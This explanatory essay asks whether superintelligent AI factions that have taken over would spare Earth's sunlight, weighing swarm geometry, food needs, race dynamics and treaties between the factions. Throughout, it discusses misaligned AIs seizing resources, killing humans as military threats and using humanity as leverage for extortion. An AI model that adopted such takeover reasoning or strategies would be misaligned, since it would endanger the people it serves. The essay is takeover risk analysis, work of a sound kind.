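Hanson's colonists pass over many stars because those stars are far away or slow to develop. Neither reason applies to the Sun, which AI factions would reach long before any other star. It gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much power as people use. Earth catches so little of this light that some people expect superintelligences (AIs that far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work) to leave it alone.

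### A billionaire and $77

In 2024 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared hoping that superintelligences would leave Earth its sunlight to hoping that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, would give a stranger $77. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and $77 was the same fraction of Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion. He could send the money without noticing the loss, but his wealth doesn't give him a reason to do it.

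The fraction is right. Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disk with an area of π*r*², where *r* is its radius. Its share is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometers and orbits an average of 149.6 million kilometers from the Sun, so it intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or about 174,000 terawatts.

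Yudkowsky's comparison shows that if AIs don't care about people at all, the size of the solar system won't save us, because an AI that can always use more energy does slightly better by taking Earth's share of sunlight too. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could earn enough to pay for that sunlight either. The argument is correct given its assumption that AIs don't care about people, which it isn't meant to prove.

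The comparison is unfair in one way, since Arnault's stranger wants a gift, while people on Earth only want to keep the sunlight they already have. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 wouldn't steal it from one either. But this difference protects humans only if AIs also object to stealing, and that objection is a motive of the kind Yudkowsky says we would need.

His argument also requires some AI to want all the sunlight. He thinks companies will build one, because if an AI were satisfied with one solar panel and left everyone alone, its developer would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. This is plausible, and more so with several factions. Even if nine of them are content with a few gigawatts each, Earth still loses its sunlight if the tenth keeps building and the others don't stop it.

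### Leaving a gap

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) describes how building one would affect Earth, using a design that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013. In that design, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up, and the machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years. Earth's sunlight hardly changes for the first 27 years, falls by a few percent in the 28th and mostly disappears in the last two or three.

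The builders could spare Earth by keeping collectors out of a narrow band that runs all the way around the Sun in the plane of Earth's orbit. The band has to be as wide as Earth, so its share of the sphere is

(2π*d* × 2*r*) / 4π*d*² = *r*/*d*

or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This gap would keep Earth lit all year without anyone steering a collector. On Arnault's scale it costs about $7 million instead of $77. Drescher's alternative is for collectors to move aside whenever they would pass between Earth and the Sun. That brings the loss of light back down to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but every collector then needs sensors and engines.

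Both figures treat the Sun as a point, which works only for collectors near Earth's orbit. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so closer to the Sun, the light on its way to Earth fills a much wider beam. At Mercury's distance, where Drescher puts the swarm, the gap would have to be a band about 860,000 kilometers wide, which would take up 0.7 percent of the sphere. The same share of Arnault's fortune is more than $1 billion. A second layer of collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth, but building it would take more material and time.

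Keeping the band empty would also be difficult. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, a swarm needs orbits with many different tilts to collect light in all directions. Every tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per revolution, so freely orbiting collectors would keep passing through the gap. To avoid shading Earth, they would have to turn edge-on as they crossed, or be so light that the pressure of sunlight could hold them in place. The mirrors in the 2013 design weigh 3.92 kilograms per square meter, more than two thousand times too much for that. Drescher adds that even a swarm built to spare Earth would begin to shade it if nobody replaced collectors that failed or drifted, so sparing Earth would require maintenance for as long as people lived there.

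If the swarm's waste heat spread evenly, Earth would still receive about as much energy as it does now. Earth's surface would freeze within months, as Drescher expects, only if the swarm sent most of its heat or power elsewhere. Crops would die in either case, because plants can't grow on infrared light. If the builders left a gap for sunlight, they would also have to direct the waste heat away from Earth. Otherwise Earth would get its normal sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared, which would make it far too hot.

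### How much sunlight people need

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough to keep everyone's body going. That is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight Earth receives. Growing food takes far more sunlight. The world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland receive about 200 watts per square meter on average, or about 3 million gigawatts in total, nearly 4,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. The gap is so large because plants store only a little of the light that reaches them, people can't eat most of the plant matter, fields lie bare for part of the year, and livestock eat much of the harvest. People also rely on the sunlight that falls outside their fields for warmth and rain.

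Synthetic food could close most of this gap. Companies already make protein powder from bacteria that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. If factories could turn a quarter of their electricity into food energy, feeding everyone would take 3,200 gigawatts, close to the world's average electricity use today. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight they receive could supply that from about 80,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Austria or half a percent of present cropland.

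Feeding people from factories would take far fewer resources, and they could survive even under a dark sky if someone also kept them warm. But they would depend more on whoever owned the factories. A farmer with her own field and normal sunlight can feed herself without anyone's permission, while a person fed by a faction's factory needs that faction to keep supplying food every day.

### What a month costs

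The best reply to the sunlight argument came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, before Yudkowsky made his comparison. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He thinks the main drawback of sparing people is delay, and that keeping Earth livable would slow industry by closer to a month than a year.

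Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, gives similar figures. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth.

We can check the one-in-a-billion figure with simple geometry. A spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach places up to 15 billion light-years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks by three parts in 15 billion, or one part in 5 billion. A month's delay shrinks it by about one part in 60 billion.

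Even an AI that cared only slightly about people could be willing to leave them Earth and its sunlight. Christiano notes that a trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and that most societies would spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment or respecting gods they probably don't believe in. He argues that minds tend to have messy preferences, and that there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilization that made it.

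Nate Soares, who wrote *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks making an AI care slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it good aims in general. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something similar to humans, but expects it to build an improved version of whatever it liked, much as people who were fond of wolves eventually bred pugs. He also doesn't take chatbots' considerate behavior as much evidence that they care, because a system can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself.

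Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He gives an 85 percent chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. That makes the chance that the motive exists and works about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8). He then allows for AIs that care more than slightly and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which lowers the chance of mass death from expansion to about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that expansion kills everyone. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want people dead, he expects about half of humanity to die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction.

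These personal estimates depend heavily on the 85 percent. A reader who replied to Redwood Research's notes gives no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care even a little. If we put 12 percent into the same calculation, the 70 percent falls to about 10 percent. We have no good evidence for choosing between the two figures, but Greenblatt and Christiano are right that sparing humans would take few enough resources for weak motives to matter. It is therefore hard to justify being nearly certain, on grounds of resources alone, that everyone would die.

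### Why slight concern might not be enough

An AI could care slightly about people and still do nothing for them. A construction company might be willing to pay a dollar to save a bird's nest, but if it is nobody's job to look for nests, the bulldozers will destroy them anyway. Greenblatt says people and organizations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources but have little to do with their main work. He thinks AIs in charge of a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers it plausible but unlikely that they would never act on such priorities. His view seems reasonable for a task like leaving a gap in a swarm to let sunlight reach Earth, which the designers could plan from the start. It is less convincing for people's other needs, such as medicine and clean water, which would take constant attention.

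Impatient AIs might also refuse to wait. If an AI values next year's resources 10 percent less than this year's, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by nearly 1 percent, which is about ten million times as large as a loss of one billionth. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over, and might prefer to make a deal with people.

A further objection is that humans would fight back. If the climate were becoming unlivable, people would attack the factories heating it. Either they would win early, or the AI would want to get rid of them as a threat, and a very weak wish to keep them alive wouldn't stop it. On this view, an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and Greenblatt gives too much weight to the outcomes in between.

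The objection works best for an AI that people can still hurt. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced AI civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the same discussion adds that guarding each person with several superintelligences would not take many more resources than feeding that person. But these estimates assume the AIs have no serious enemies. In a close race, people who couldn't defeat a faction by themselves might still help its rival, as resistance fighters in occupied countries helped the Allied armies. The first faction might then deliberately kill them for military reasons, rather than crowd them out.

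### A month in a race

Greenblatt's exception for racing AIs that can't coordinate applies only if an AI would have to give up a substantial share of its resources to spare people. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs would lose almost nothing in the long run if they all delayed expansion by a few days, but if only one delayed, its rival might take most of what they are competing for.

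How much a month matters depends on how fast the economies grow. If two factions start out equal and one waits a month, the other ends up ahead by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

The table also shows what share of a contested prize the faction that waited would win if both factions put the same fraction of their output into arms.

| Doubling time | Rival's size compared with the faction that waited | Share of the prize, decisiveness of 1 | Share of the prize, decisiveness of 3 |
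|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 49% | 46% |
| 6 months | 1.12 times | 47% | 41% |
| 1 month | 2 times | 33% | 11% |
| 1 week | 20 times | 5% | 0.01% |

Binder's central estimate for the fastest doubling time, four to eight months, is close to the second row. At that rate, a faction could wait a month and still be a serious competitor, unless weapons were very decisive. With weekly doubling, a faction that waited a month would lose its independence.

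Even at the slow end, a race greatly raises how much a faction must care about people to wait on its own. With yearly doubling and a decisiveness of 1, a faction that waits gives up about 3 percent of what it would otherwise have won, so it would have to care about people roughly that much. That level of concern is about 30 million times the billionth that would be enough without a race.

The twentyfold gap in the last row is probably too pessimistic, because it combines very fast growth with a delay that may apply only to slower growth. Christiano suggests that if AI developed extremely quickly, the delay would be hours or days. The gap depends on the delay as a fraction of the doubling time, so a one-month delay when industry doubles every year has the same effect as a 14-hour delay when it doubles every week. The delay from feeding humans scales in this way, since a faction with faster-growing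 industry also outgrows a fixed food requirement sooner.

But some delays might be harder to shorten. To keep Earth cool, a faction would have to stop adding industry on the ground at perhaps 500 terawatts, while a rival that ignored waste heat could keep building there for about three more doublings. If factories in space could grow as fast, moving there early would put the faction at little disadvantage. If the move delayed growth by one doubling time, the faction would end up half the size of its rival, which is much worse than the first row of the table suggests.

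The sunlight argument also depends on Earth's sunlight being a tiny fraction of the power a faction has, which is true only at the very end of the race. Until then, Earth's sunlight is large by comparison.

| Power a faction uses | Earth's sunlight, by comparison |
|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (the whole world today) | 8,700 times as much |
| 510 terawatts | 340 times as much |
| 1 percent of the Sun's output | One part in 22 million |
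| All of the Sun's output | One part in 2.2 billion |

In the early years, a faction already in space would have little need for Earth's sunlight, since plenty would be unclaimed elsewhere. Earth would be worth fighting over then for its mines, factories and power lines. Once a faction had a large part of the Sun's output, it could light and feed everyone with a tiny share of it, even while competing with other factions, but people would first have to survive the years when the factions still depended on Earth.

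### Agreeing to exempt Earth

If every faction waited the same month, none would fall behind, and the loss would fall back to about a billionth. Factions that cared slightly about people would therefore gain from an agreement to leave Earth enough light, land and cool air for people to live. Indifferent factions would lose so little that a very small incentive should persuade them to join.

An agreement about Earth would be easier to verify than most arms treaties. Each faction could measure the sunlight reaching Earth, the air temperature and the land others had built on. A large factory is hard to hide because it gives off heat, which also shows whose factory it is. Secret weapons research would be much harder to detect, but the agreement wouldn't need to cover it.

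Detecting a violation is useful only if the other factions can respond in time. If a faction doubled in size every year, two weeks of unnoticed building on Earth would make it less than 3 percent larger. If it doubled every week, it would become four times as large, and possibly too strong to punish. Cheating would also be more tempting early on, when it could give a faction a lasting lead. Once the swarm was complete, filling a gap the size of Earth would gain a faction only one part in 2.2 billion, too little to justify risking a war.

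Human rivals have exempted territory from their competition before. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each of these countries inspect the others' stations at any time. The treaty held through the rest of the Cold War. But Antarctica had little economic or military use, so the signatories gave up little. AI factions that still had most of their industry on Earth would give up much more by exempting it.

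The factions would also have to share the burden of a ban on new building on Earth. Suppose faction A has four fifths of its factories on Earth and faction B has four fifths of its factories in space. The ban would hurt A far more, so A would refuse unless B made up the difference, perhaps with some of its solar collectors. B would have to compensate A in advance, because A could not rely on a promise of later compensation once it had fallen behind.

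An agreement between AIs might not cover people. Someone in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* says several AIs could divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Since people would have little to offer the AIs or threaten them with, at least one faction would have to bring up human interests.

### One faction that cares

A single faction that cared about people could give the others energy in exchange for sparing humans. Suppose it owned 1 percent of the Sun's output and the others were indifferent to people. If all the collectors could steer out of the way of Earth's sunlight, the faction could replace the lost light with one part in 22 million of its share. If the swarm instead had a simple empty band at Mercury's distance, the loss would be 0.7 percent of the Sun's output, and replacing it would take nearly three quarters of the faction's share.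 A faction with a small share would therefore have good reason to influence the swarm's design before anyone built it.

A faction could also take people in, but only moving them into space would get them away from the heat of rival factories. Lifting 8 billion people out of Earth's gravity, at a ton per person including body weight, would require at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules, or about nine months of the world's energy use at today's rate. A faction with 510 terawatts could supply that in under two weeks, though real rockets would need several times more energy, and people would also need somewhere to live when they arrived.

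Guarding Earth by force would be harder, because a rival could make the planet unlivable without conquering it, by shading it from millions of kilometers away or heating it from the rival's own territory. The faction that cared would have to be strong enough to stop its rivals everywhere, or at least to make them expect a damaging war. A faction with half of all resources might manage this, but one with a tenth probably couldn't.

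Rivals could also exploit the caring faction's concern for humans. A faction that gained nothing from darkening Earth could still threaten to do it unless the caring faction gave up territory. Redwood Research's notes mention threats of this kind as one reason an AI might harm people, and warn that the results could be worse than death. The caring faction could refuse to give in to any threat, as some governments refuse to pay ransoms, but that protects people only if its rivals believe it will refuse; otherwise, its concern for humans could make them a target.
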